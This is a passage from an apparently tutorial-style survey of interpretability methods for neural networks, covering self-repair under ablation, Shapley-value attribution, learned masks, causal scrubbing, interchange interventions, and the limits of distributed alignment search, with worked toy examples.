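change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

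Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's direct effect, even though every other component's output is unchanged.

The replacement value matters here too. For one head in a small model, the scale factor shrank on about 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the same model could raise the correct token's logit even where that head had been helping.

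Rushing and Nanda estimated that the change of scale may explain 30% of self-repair. They traced another part to small groups of MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components have written, but erase less after an ablation. These neurons differed from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism.

Ablating the name movers in the indirect-object circuit triggers self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this self-repair to the two negative name movers, which have less to suppress once the name movers stop promoting "John".

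### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a single explanation: the components that seem to step in were already pushing in the opposite direction, and the ablation only releases them. They tested this on four open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral). Each model judged whether statements were true or false, and every statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted.

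In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this core, Ahmad and colleagues moved it along a scale:

a(λ) = midpoint + λ · (a(x) − a(x′))/2

where a(x) and a(x′) are its activations on the statement and on the partner, and the midpoint lies halfway between them. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at 0 it favours neither verdict, and at −1 it has its partner's value. At each setting they measured how much a later neuron r contributed to the right verdict. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1 the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

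contribution of r = own + γ · λ

If own is 1 and γ is −2, the neuron pushes against the right verdict in the intact model (−1) and towards it once the core is neutral (+1). An ordinary ablation would measure only those two points, so the neuron would look like a backup that had switched on. A real backup's effect should stay flat until the core's signal drops far enough, and then rise.

Of the 81 later neurons and other directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at two others, with a typical error of 9% of the range. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach behaved the same way.

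This is good evidence against threshold-like backups on the true-or-false task, but weaker evidence about self-repair in general. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may not be typical. They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This is far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but that figure covers the whole recovery of the logit on ordinary text, while the 4.5% covers only selected components on one task.

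*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation in a vision model depends on what the ablated block computes, not on the size of the disturbance. The paper compares ablation with disturbances of the same size, at the same place, that are unrelated to the block's computation. Any study that removes several units at once could use such a control, since removing more units usually causes a larger disturbance.

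The three-unit network has no backups or counterweights, since removing h1 does not change h2. But the practical problem is still that one number from the intact network is not enough.

### Giving each unit a share

The simplest approach is to ablate random groups of units. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted text, ablates 4, 6 or 8 of the 8 attention heads in a layer, drawing three random groups of each size. This can show how damage grows with the number of heads removed, but three draws from the 70 possible groups of four are too few to divide the damage fairly among the heads.

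Game theory has a rule for that division. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of a joint venture whose members are worth more in some combinations than in others. Let v(S) be the network's score when the units in the set S work normally and all the others are ablated. Start with every unit ablated and restore them one by one in some order. Each unit gets credit for the change in score when it returns. The Shapley value of a unit is its average credit over all n! possible orders:

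φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [ v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ) ]

where the sum runs over the orders, and Pᵢ is the set of units restored before i.

For the three-unit network on x = 1, with zero as the replacement, the output reaches 1 as soon as h3 and at least one of h1 and h2 are back:

| Order of return | Unit that brings the output to 1 |
|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3 | h3 |
| h2, h1, h3 | h3 |
| h1, h3, h2 | h3 |
| h2, h3, h1 | h3 |
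| h3, h1, h2 | h1 |
| h3, h2, h1 | h2 |

So h3 gets 4/6, or 2/3, and h1 and h2 get 1/6 each. Removing units one at a time gave h1 and h2 nothing.

Shapley showed that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to v(all units) − v(no units).
- **Symmetry:** units that are interchangeable get the same value.
- **Null player:** a unit that never changes the score gets zero.
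- **Additivity:** if the score is the sum of two scores, each unit's value is the sum of its values for the two.

Additivity is convenient because the value for the average score over a test set is the average of the values for the individual inputs.

Trying every order is impractical except in very small networks, but a random sample of orders gives an unbiased estimate of each unit's value. In the example, h1 gets a credit of 1 in a sixth of the orders and 0 in the rest, so the standard error of its estimated value would be about 0.037 after 100 random orders and 0.012 after 1,000. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, 1,000 orders take roughly 144,000 runs through the test set.

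Sampling orders implies a particular intervention distribution over sets, in which the number of other units present when a unit returns is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. Flipping a coin to decide whether each of the other units is present gives a different measure, the Banzhaf value. It would be 1/4 each for h1 and h2 and 3/4 for h3. These add up to 5/4, although the output rises by only 1 when all three units return.

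### Nineteen neurons playing Space Invaders

Jonas and Kording had used a game-playing chip to show how little a complete set of single removals can explain. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) asked whether removing many elements together would explain more. They chose a network small enough to inspect afterwards.

An evolutionary algorithm produced a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that played Space Invaders. The algorithm could add and delete connections as well as adjust weights. Twelve of the neurons received a compressed version of the screen, and six represented the possible actions. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person. Its score fell to 175 when it received noise instead of the screen.

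Fakhar and Hilgetag first lesioned each neuron on its own by cutting all its connections, and then each connection on its own. Each damaged network played 512 rounds of 16 games. Two input neurons, −1 and −9, mattered a great deal, and most of the others hardly mattered. Removing neuron 0 made almost no difference.

Cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage, yet removing neuron 0, which cuts that connection and ten others, did no harm.

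They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which covered about 70,000 different combinations of lesions. Neuron 0 now ranked first among the neurons. Its self-loop had a high positive value, and the connection from input −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative one, although cutting that input connection alone had almost no effect.

Neuron 0 represents the action "do nothing". Input −4 excites it, and its inhibitory self-loop keeps its activity low. Cutting only the loop lets neuron 0 overwhelm the other actions, so the player sits still until the aliens shoot it. Cutting the input as well removes the excitation, and the network plays normally again. Neurologists call such cases the Sprague effect, after experiments on cats in which a second brain lesion reversed a deficit caused by the first.

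The signs of the Shapley values follow from a simplified version with only these two connections, where normal play counts as 1 and freezing as 0:

| Input from −4 | Self-loop | Score |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 |
| intact | cut | 0 |
| cut | intact | 1 |
| cut | cut | 1 |

Restoring the loop first and then the input leaves the score unchanged at both steps. Restoring the input first lowers the score by 1, and restoring the loop then raises it by 1. Averaging each connection's effect over the two orders gives 1/2 for the loop and −1/2 for the input.

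To measure how two elements depend on each other, Fakhar and Hilgetag treated them as a single element and subtracted the value that each has when the other is missing:

interaction = φ(i and j as one) − φ(i with j cut) − φ(j with i cut)

A positive result means the two do more together than separately, and a negative result means their effects overlap. In the three-unit network with x = 1, the result is −1/2 for h1 and h2 and +1/2 for h1 and h3. The sign is the opposite of that for the cross-interaction between noising effects, which was positive for h1 and h2. In the game-playing network, the self-loop and the input from −4 had the strongest positive interaction of any pair of connections.

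In the single lesions, the elements whose removal hurt the score most were also those whose removal most disturbed the correlations between the neurons' activities. This agreement had seemed to give the results independent support, but both measures remove one element at a time, so they can miss the same effects.

Neuron 0's first-place ranking is less clearly justified. It could be deleted to make the network smaller without hurting its performance, as single removal correctly shows. The loop and the input do not fully explain the ranking either, because removing the whole neuron removes both connections together. The Shapley analysis was useful because it identified a connection that single cuts had missed. Understanding that connection required examining the wiring and the recorded activity.

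### Quiet units with large contributions

The Shapley method can also test whether a unit's activity is a good guide to its importance. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) applied it to a network of 36 units that had learned to continue a chaotic time series. They computed a value for every unit at every moment, so that the values at each moment added up to the network's output.

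The activity of unit 32 stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007 throughout, but the unit made a large contribution. Across the network, the correlation between a unit's activity and its contribution ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. This was partly because larger weights to the output magnified the activity of some units.

This qualifies what Hayne and colleagues found in image classifiers, where removing selective but inactive units often did little. Removing a unit with low activation can still do harm if later weights are large enough to make up for the low activation. But the time series was an unusual test because the network feeds its own output back in. Small changes grow in a chaotic system, so part of a unit's apparent contribution at a late moment may be the accumulated result of an earlier disturbance.

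### The limits of an average

Shapley values still depend on the replacement. Take the three-unit network again and let the score be 1 minus the absolute error, averaged over both inputs:

| Replacement | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Mean | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

h3 is four times as important as h1 when units are replaced with zeros, but contributes nothing when they are replaced with their means. Averaging over thousands of sets makes the estimate more precise but cannot correct for a poor replacement value, and most runs contain many replacements. Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned units by cutting their connections, which is equivalent to replacing their outputs with zero.

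A single average also doesn't show how units work together. Suppose a and b are both 1, and consider three outputs: a · b, which requires both units; min(1, a + b), which requires only one; and (a + b)/2, where each unit adds half. With zero as the replacement, a and b each have a Shapley value of 1/2 in all three cases, but their interaction is +1 in the first, −1 in the second and 0 in the third.

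Redundancy makes the scores even harder to interpret. If the three-unit network had k copies of h1 instead of two, h3 would score k/(k + 1) and each copy would score 1/(k(k + 1)). With ten copies, each would score 1/110, or less than 1%. Keeping only the units that score above 1% would remove every copy, and the output would be stuck at 0.

GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP units, so ablating them in 1,000 orders would take about 37 million runs through the test set. Ghorbani and Zou's *Neuron Shapley* (2020), which Fakhar and Hilgetag list among the available estimators, applies the method to neurons in deep networks. A common way to save time is to start from the intact network, ablate units in random order, and stop once performance reaches chance. This assumes that further ablation cannot restore performance, which was false for the Space Invaders player.

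### Searching for one good set

A researcher who wants to remove trees from generated pictures needs to find one set of units that does this, and doesn't need to know each unit's average share. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, searched for such sets in networks that turn random numbers into photographs of churches, bedrooms and other scenes. They worked with a layer of 512 units, which contains about 4 × 10³⁵ sets of 20.

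To make the search feasible, they replaced the yes-or-no choice for each unit with a dial αᵤ between 0 and 1. If rᵤ is the unit's activation and kᵤ a fixed value typical of the object, then

partial removal: rᵤ becomes (1 − αᵤ) · rᵤ
partial insertion: rᵤ becomes αᵤ · kᵤ + (1 − αᵤ) · rᵤ

A separate network counted the object's pixels in the picture. Bau and colleagues used gradient descent to find an intervention strength for each unit that maximised the difference in this count between insertion and removal, with a penalty on large strengths to keep the set of units small. They then ranked the units by strength and intervened fully on the top 20.

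Removing a set of 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows from pictures of conference rooms, depending on which set was removed. Tables and chairs only shrank, and windows were hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network treats some objects as optional and others as part of what makes a scene a conference room or a bedroom. Another possible explanation is that removing 20 units leaves enough others to produce the object. In a similar network for dining rooms, 31 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables.

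Insertion with the same 20 units produced doors on church buildings, in a size and style that suited each building. It failed in the sky or on a tree because later layers cancelled the change. Tests on sky alone would have suggested that these units have nothing to do with doors.

Bau and colleagues also picked out by eye 20 units that were active in flawed pictures. Removing them reduced the usual measure of distance between the statistics of the generated pictures and those of real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units were removed.

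De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, let the search choose the replacement values as well. They studied an older type of language model, a recurrent network with 1,300 hidden units. The intervention on its hidden state h is

ĥ = (1 − m) · h + m · b

where, for each unit, the mask m is 1 to replace the activation and 0 to leave it, and b is the new value. The aim was to flip a prediction with as few changes as possible. After "The kid behind the tree", for instance, the model should prefer "avoid" to "avoids".

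Gradient descent cannot directly optimise a mask of zeros and ones because the mask values cannot change gradually. De Cao and colleagues therefore drew the mask at random during the search and adjusted each unit's chance of being selected. They used a distribution that can return exactly 0 but also values between 0 and 1, so the result changes smoothly with those chances. At the end, they kept the units whose expected mask value was above one half. Like the Shapley value, the method starts with a distribution over sets of units, but training narrows it to a single set.

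Changing an average of 5.7 units at the subject of the sentence switched the verb between singular and plural 91.5% of the time. In a second task, changing an average of 5.3 units switched the pronoun after a profession between "he" and "she" 93.9% of the time. Testing every set of just four units would have meant trying about 118 billion combinations.

De Cao and colleagues conclude that the units they found have no other discernible role. This is supported by the fact that penalising changes to other predictions made little difference to the results. However, the sentences came from templates with small vocabularies, so a second role could easily go unnoticed. Flipping the verb also shows only that the units can control its number when set to specially chosen values, and they may not do so normally.

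The set is not unique either. In a 2021 preprint of the same paper, De Cao and colleagues repeated the search 25 times for the verb task, this time changing the units at every word. Three units appeared in every run, but three others appeared in only 56%, 44% and 32% of them. An earlier team, removing units one at a time, had already identified the unit that appeared in 44% of runs. A single run of the search would more likely than not have missed it, because other units could be enough without it.

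## Testing a whole explanation with many interventions

Shapley values and learned masks show which units affect the output and by how much, but not what those units compute. Wang and colleagues' explanation of the indirect-object task also describes what each class of heads does. To test it, we have to check whether the network computes the answer in the way the explanation describes.

An explanation like this predicts the results of many interventions. If a head carries only the position of the repeated name, replacing its activation with one from another sentence that repeats a name in the same position should not change the answer. An activation from a sentence with the repeated name in a different position should change the answer in a predictable way. There are too many possible swaps to try them all, so researchers sample them from a distribution and score the explanation on how well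 its predictions match the results.

Some tests check less of the explanation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests whether six published circuits preserve the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in them, and whether they are free of unnecessary parts. A circuit could pass all three tests even if its discoverers had misunderstood what every head in it does.

### Causal scrubbing

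*Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) describes a test of the more detailed kind. The test replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the explanation is right, all in the same run, and then checks whether the network performs as well as before.

The researcher first writes the hypothesis down in three parts:

1. A graph of the network, in which each node is a computation and the arrows show what feeds into it. The researcher can regroup the computations, for instance by splitting a layer's output into a sum of terms, as long as the graph still computes the same function.
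2. A smaller graph, the interpretation, whose nodes compute things a person can understand.
3. A correspondence that matches each node of the small graph to a node of the large one. Any node left without a match is unimportant, according to the hypothesis.

Redwood Research's example is a network that takes in three numbers and answers true or false. Nodes A, B and C feed into D, which gives the answer. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of them is. Node C and the third number are unimportant under this hypothesis.

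This hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement. An important node can take its activation from any input on which its matching check has the same result. An unimportant node can take its activation from any input at all. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes these replacements at every level:

1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). At least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3, so the answer is true.
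2. Draw another input for which D should give the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4). The task is now to compute D for this input.
3. For A, draw an input whose first number is greater than 3, as 8 is, such as (4, 2, 9). For B, draw one whose second number is not, as 0 is not, such as (1, 3, 5). For C, draw any input.
4. A should depend only on the first number, so keep the 4 and take the other two numbers from another random input. Do the same for B, keeping only the 3.
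5. Run the network forward from these pieces and compare its answer with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).
6. Repeat the process for many reference inputs and average the results.

By the end, no part of the network is still processing the reference input. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should still be true, because each replacement matches the original in the only respect that matters.

The hypothesis and the dataset between them determine the intervention distribution, so the researcher doesn't have to pick one. An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proves that each node of the interpretation receives the same mix of values as it does on ordinary inputs, and that everything else is as random as this condition allows. (In technical terms, it is the maximum-entropy distribution.)

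Unimportant nodes can all take their activations from the same random input or from separate ones. Using separate inputs tests a stronger hypothesis, because it also destroys any correlations between those nodes. By default, the algorithm uses one random input for all the unimportant nodes that feed into the same node.

### Scrubbing the three-unit network

Suppose someone has noticed that denoising h1 restores the output, and concludes that x reaches y only through h1. The interpretation is then a chain from x to h1 to y, with h2 and h3 unimportant. Causal scrubbing keeps h1 at its value for the reference input x, since the only inputs that agree on h1 have the same x. It takes h2 and h3 from a random input x′:

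| x | x′ | h1 | h2 | y | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |

The hypothesis passes every test when x = 1, but it scores 75% across both values of x, because h2 alone can turn the output on when x = 0.

Redwood Research usually reports performance on a different scale, the percentage of loss recovered:

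recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − intact loss)

The shuffled loss is the network's loss when its outputs are scored against the right answers to other, random inputs. In the three-unit network, with the error rate as the loss, the intact loss is 0, the shuffled loss is 1/2 and the scrubbed loss is 1/4, so the hypothesis recovers 50% of the loss. The 75% and 50% figures describe the same four runs, so it helps to check which scale a paper uses.

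### Parentheses and repeated phrases

In one of its applications, Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, meaning that every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one. The team had already worked out an explanation by other means and divided it into three claims:

- Three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. The third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened.
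- The first two heads get their information from one position in the string, where an earlier head has recorded the proportion of opening parentheses.
- The third head uses every position, and computes the nesting depth from right to left.

| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The score drops as the explanation becomes more detailed, because more detail allows more replacements, often stacked several layers deep. The full version could combine pieces of 51 different strings in one run. Redwood Research concludes that the explanation is reasonably accurate but misses some routes that information takes, or gets some features slightly wrong.

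The method was also applied to induction heads in a two-layer language model without MLPs. These heads continue repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and the text now ends in "A", they predict "B". In the standard account, a head in the first layer records the preceding token at each position. The induction head then attends to a position where the preceding token was "A" and copies the token at that position.

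This account recovered only 35% of the loss on web text chosen so that induction would often help. The team then revised it to let the induction head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, to let more of the first layer's output reach that head, and to make special allowance for three heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The revised account recovered 86%.

This is good evidence that the simple explanation of induction heads leaves out much of what they do, even in a tiny model. The rise to 86% is harder to interpret, because allowing information to flow along more routes also rules out replacements that might have done damage. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as one important node would permit hardly any replacements and recover 100%. So a score is informative only if we also know how detailed the explanation is, which causal scrubbing doesn't measure.

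One of the method's authors later wrote that they most regretted thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but nobody could tell whether an explanation that scored 50% was mostly right with minor omissions or essentially wrong. The same author proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. In a later review, an author said the low scores led the group to give up interpretability research a few months afterwards. However, another commenter reported that published explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

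### False explanations that pass

Low scores at least count against an explanation. A high score can be misleading, for reasons that Redwood Research mostly sets out itself.

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, since both permit the same replacements. It also needs other inputs with the required property, but if the hypothesis concerns a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 of a text, there may be only one such text on the web. Because the method requires exact matches, it can't replace an activation that represents a temperature of 20.1 degrees with one that represents 20.2. Redwood Research admits that this requirement is inconsistent with its practice of accepting explanations that only approximately preserve performance.

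An incomplete explanation can also score too well. The negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit lower the model's performance on that task. If an explanation treats them as unimportant, the test scrambles them, which removes some of their harm and can make up for the performance lost by scrambling other parts of the model.

Independent draws can have a similar effect. Suppose two nodes each add the same random error e to the output. Together they add 2e, which has four times the variance of e. If scrubbing draws the two errors from separate inputs, their sum has only twice the variance of e. The scrubbed network will then look more accurate than it should.

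*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* examines such failures in artificial computations whose correct explanation is known. Some results were reassuring. For a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, the study tested all 24 explanations that differed only in the order, and those that got more steps wrong generally had a higher loss.

But in another case a false explanation recovered 100% of the loss. The program adds up several digits and a last number that is either 1 or −1, then adds 2 by mistake, so its answer is always too high by 2. According to the false explanation, the program ignores the last number. Scrubbing therefore replaces that number at random:

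| Right value | Replacement | Share of runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −1 | same | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is 2, the same as for the intact program, because the replacement corrects the mistake in a quarter of the runs and doubles it in another quarter.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at the results for individual inputs instead of only the average. Using mean squared error would also have revealed this mistake, since it is 4 for the intact program and 0.25 · 0 + 0.5 · 4 + 0.25 · 16 = 6 for the scrubbed one.

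Individual results are also useful in the three-unit network. If its output were h1 · h2, which requires both units, the hypothesis that x reaches y only through h1 would again score 75%. But the failures would occur at x = 1 instead of x = 0, showing that h2 is necessary rather than an alternative route.

Redwood Research suggests using an adversary to deal with false passes. The adversary may add detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the scrubbed result the most. An explanation that left out the negative name movers would then have to account for them.

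### Predicting a change

Causal scrubbing only makes replacements that should leave the behaviour unchanged, so it doesn't test whether the network responds correctly when one of the explanation's variables changes. Interchange interventions, which Geiger and colleagues developed over several papers, do test this.

The explanation is now an algorithm with named variables, along with an alignment that assigns a set of units to each variable. The researcher takes two inputs, a base and a source, and makes the same swap twice:

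1. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give one variable the value it has on the source input. Record the output.
2. Run the network on the base input, but give the units aligned with that variable the activations they have on the source input. Record the output.
3. Check whether the two outputs agree.

The first step predicts the network's output after a swap. The second step is ordinary patching, which performs the swap in the network but doesn't provide a prediction by itself. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the network's output matches the predicted output.

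*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al.) illustrates this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, then compares them.

In the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the answer is false. In the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair does not match. Setting the algorithm's first variable to its value from the source makes the algorithm treat both pairs as not matching, so its answer changes to true. If certain units in a network represent whether the first pair matches, patching in their values from the source should also change the network's answer to true.

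With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source for changing one variable, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two separate sources for changing both. The team set a network's weights by hand to follow this algorithm, and the network's answers matched the algorithm's on every swap.

For the three-unit network, the simplest algorithm copies x into a variable V and outputs V. The output after a swap should therefore be the source value. Each row shows what happens when we align V with different units:

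| Units aligned with V | Base 0, source 0 | Base 0, source 1 | Base 1, source 0 | Base 1, source 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's prediction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| h1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| h1 and h2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The failure for h1 involves the same internal state, h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, that caused the failure under causal scrubbing. Aligning V with both units gives a perfect score, but this is a weak result because h1 and h2 together carry everything in the network that depends on x, so swapping them amounts to swapping the input.

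A more detailed algorithm gives h1 and h2 separate variables, V1 and V2, each a copy of x. Suppose the algorithm's rule is that the output is on only when both variables are on. Causal scrubbing can't reject this rule, because each unit's replacement has to come from an input with the same x, so h1 and h2 stay equal and the network always gives the right answer. Interchange interventions can, because swapping V1 alone makes the two variables differ whenever the base and source differ. In those cases the algorithm predicts 0 but the network outputs 1, which brings the accuracy down to 50%. The accuracy is 100% with the correct rule, that either variable is enough to turn the output on.

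### Finding the direction to swap

Until 2023, researchers had to decide in advance which units to align with each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that someone who tests the wrong alignments may miss a structure that is there. Searching through every possible alignment takes too long in a large network. It may also be pointless, because a variable might not correspond to any particular set of units.

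Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. The network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and should answer true only if both are 1. It rotates them by 20 degrees to get its two hidden activations:

h1 = 0.94 · x1 − 0.34 · x2
h2 = 0.34 · x1 + 0.94 · x2

It outputs true if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. For (1, 1), the sum is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and for the other inputs it is at most 1.28.

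The alignment that seems natural, h1 with the first input and h2 with the second, fails for the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Taking the first variable from the source gives the algorithm two ones, so it outputs true. In the network, the same intervention changes h1 to 0.60 and leaves h2 at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the output is false.

The information about x1 is still there, but it is spread over both units. If we rotate the hidden activations back by 20 degrees, the first and second coordinates are exactly x1 and x2. Swapping the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives the right answer for every base and source.

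Distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation automatically:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates that each variable may use.
2. Start with some rotation of the layer's activations.
3. Draw a base and a source. Rotate both sets of activations, copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate back.
4. Let the rest of the network run, and compare its output with the algorithm's prediction.
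5. Use gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the two agree more often. The network's own weights stay the same.

Like Bau and colleagues' search for sets of units, this replaces a choice among separate options with numbers that can change gradually.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network trained on examples of the task with two pairs, and found an alignment with 100% accuracy. They also fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The algorithm for this task had one variable, representing whether the first word implies the second, and the accuracy was again 100%.

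Despite the equal scores, the two networks work differently. In the language model, the team could split the supposed variable into representations of the first and second words. The model had stored the two words separately at that point. It need not have worked out how they were related to get a perfect score, because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. In the network for pairs, the representation of whether two objects match could not be split into representations of the objects. Only this result supports the claim that the network had computed the variable.

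A direction found with a learned rotation can affect the output through pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, so a successful swap does not prove that the network normally uses that direction.

### Averages and worst cases

Interchange accuracy is one of many possible scores. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues give a general definition of how well an algorithm approximates a network. It requires three choices:

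- a similarity measure, Sim, which compares the state of the algorithm with the state of the network translated into the algorithm's variables;
- a probability distribution, P, over interventions;
- a statistic, S, which turns the comparisons into one number.

Let I be an intervention on the network and I* the matching intervention on the algorithm. The score is

S over I ~ P of Sim( translated network state under I, algorithm state under I* )

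If Sim is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and S is the mean, the result is interchange accuracy. If Sim measures distance instead of similarity, lower scores are better.

Their example of an imperfect approximation is an adding machine described by an algorithm that handles only multiples of 10. Rounding down turns 17 + 25 into 10 + 20 = 30, while the true sum of 42 rounds down to 40. The algorithm is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs. The average distance is therefore 4.5, the median is 0, and the maximum is 10. This algorithm might satisfy someone who wants rough totals, but not someone who needs to know whether a sum has crossed a limit of 40.

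The distribution matters just as much as the statistic. Suppose x is 1 with probability q in the three-unit network, and we draw the base and source independently. Aligning V with h1 fails only when the base is 1 and the source is 0, so

accuracy = 1 − q · (1 − q)

This accuracy is 75% at q = 0.5 and just over 99% at q = 0.01, although the network and the algorithm are the same. When nearly all the inputs are 0, nearly all the swaps exchange a 0 for another 0 and can't fail. If we leave out swaps between equal inputs, the accuracy is 50% for any q, and h3's accuracy falls from 50% to 0%. Omitting swaps that should not affect the output, or at least reporting them separately, seems a sensible default.

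A wrong alignment can still have a high average score, as in the network that rotates its inputs by 20 degrees. Of the 16 possible swaps of h1, one for each pair of base and source, only the one described above fails. The wrong alignment therefore scores 94% and the correct one 100%, a difference that a reader could easily dismiss as noise.

A worst-case score depends on which interventions are permitted, but not on how often each occurs. Geiger and colleagues cite an earlier proposal by Beckers and others to use the largest distance over all permitted interventions. By that standard, a single failure is enough to reject the alignment with h1 in either the three-unit network or the rotating one.

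The worst case is also much harder to compute. A thousand random swaps without a failure do not rule out a failure that occurs once in ten thousand, and in a large network nobody can check every pair of inputs. Since trained networks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly, a strict worst-case test would reject almost every explanation, including useful ones. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the standard should depend on the purpose, and that some inputs should require perfect agreement where safety is at stake. For most studies, reporting the average along with the worst group of swaps found would be a good start.

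### An alignment for every algorithm

All of these scores take the alignment as given. Rotations are a fairly restricted kind of alignment because they can only mix activations in fixed proportions. They suit networks that store each variable as a direction in activation space, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and Geiger and colleagues argue against assuming it because some networks may store information in more complicated ways. They would allow any invertible map and treat each proposed alignment as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

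Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm. The proof relies on a few conditions that they consider fairly weak. One is that different inputs produce different activations, so the layer loses no information about the input. Another is that the rest of the network can produce every possible output.

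A small case shows how a flexible map does this. A layer holds two bits, a and b, copied straight from the input. Later layers output 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose someone claims that this layer already contains a variable V for whether the bits differ. Swapping a alone gives the predicted output only when the base and source happen to have the same b, which is half the time. Now relabel the layer's states:

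(a, b) becomes (V, b), where V is 1 if a and b differ and 0 otherwise

This map is invertible, since V and b together determine a. The test of the claim takes V from the source, keeps b from the base, and converts the pair back to a and b. The new a makes the bits differ or match as they did in the source, so the output always agrees with the prediction. The accuracy is 100% because the map compares the bits, even though the layer has computed nothing. The same relabelling would work on the raw input.

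Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in experiments. They repeated the original tests of distributed alignment search, replacing the rotations with more flexible maps. In the task with two pairs, the original study had found the first layer easier to align than the others, but this difference disappeared with the more flexible maps. Untrained networks with random weights reached an accuracy of over 80%.

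The next experiments used the indirect-object task and the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes. With flexible maps, even models with random weights reached 100%. The smallest trained models could also be aligned with the algorithm almost perfectly, although they can't do the task.

If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the model gives its usual answer. A model that often answers wrongly would fail many of these swaps, so if it scores 100%, the test can't have contained many of them. Including more of them would lower the scores of models that fail the task, although a flexible map could still score well on a model that does the task.

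Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, and there is growing evidence that some networks store information this way. But if every map is allowed, a perfect score is no longer evidence for the explanation being tested, and there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

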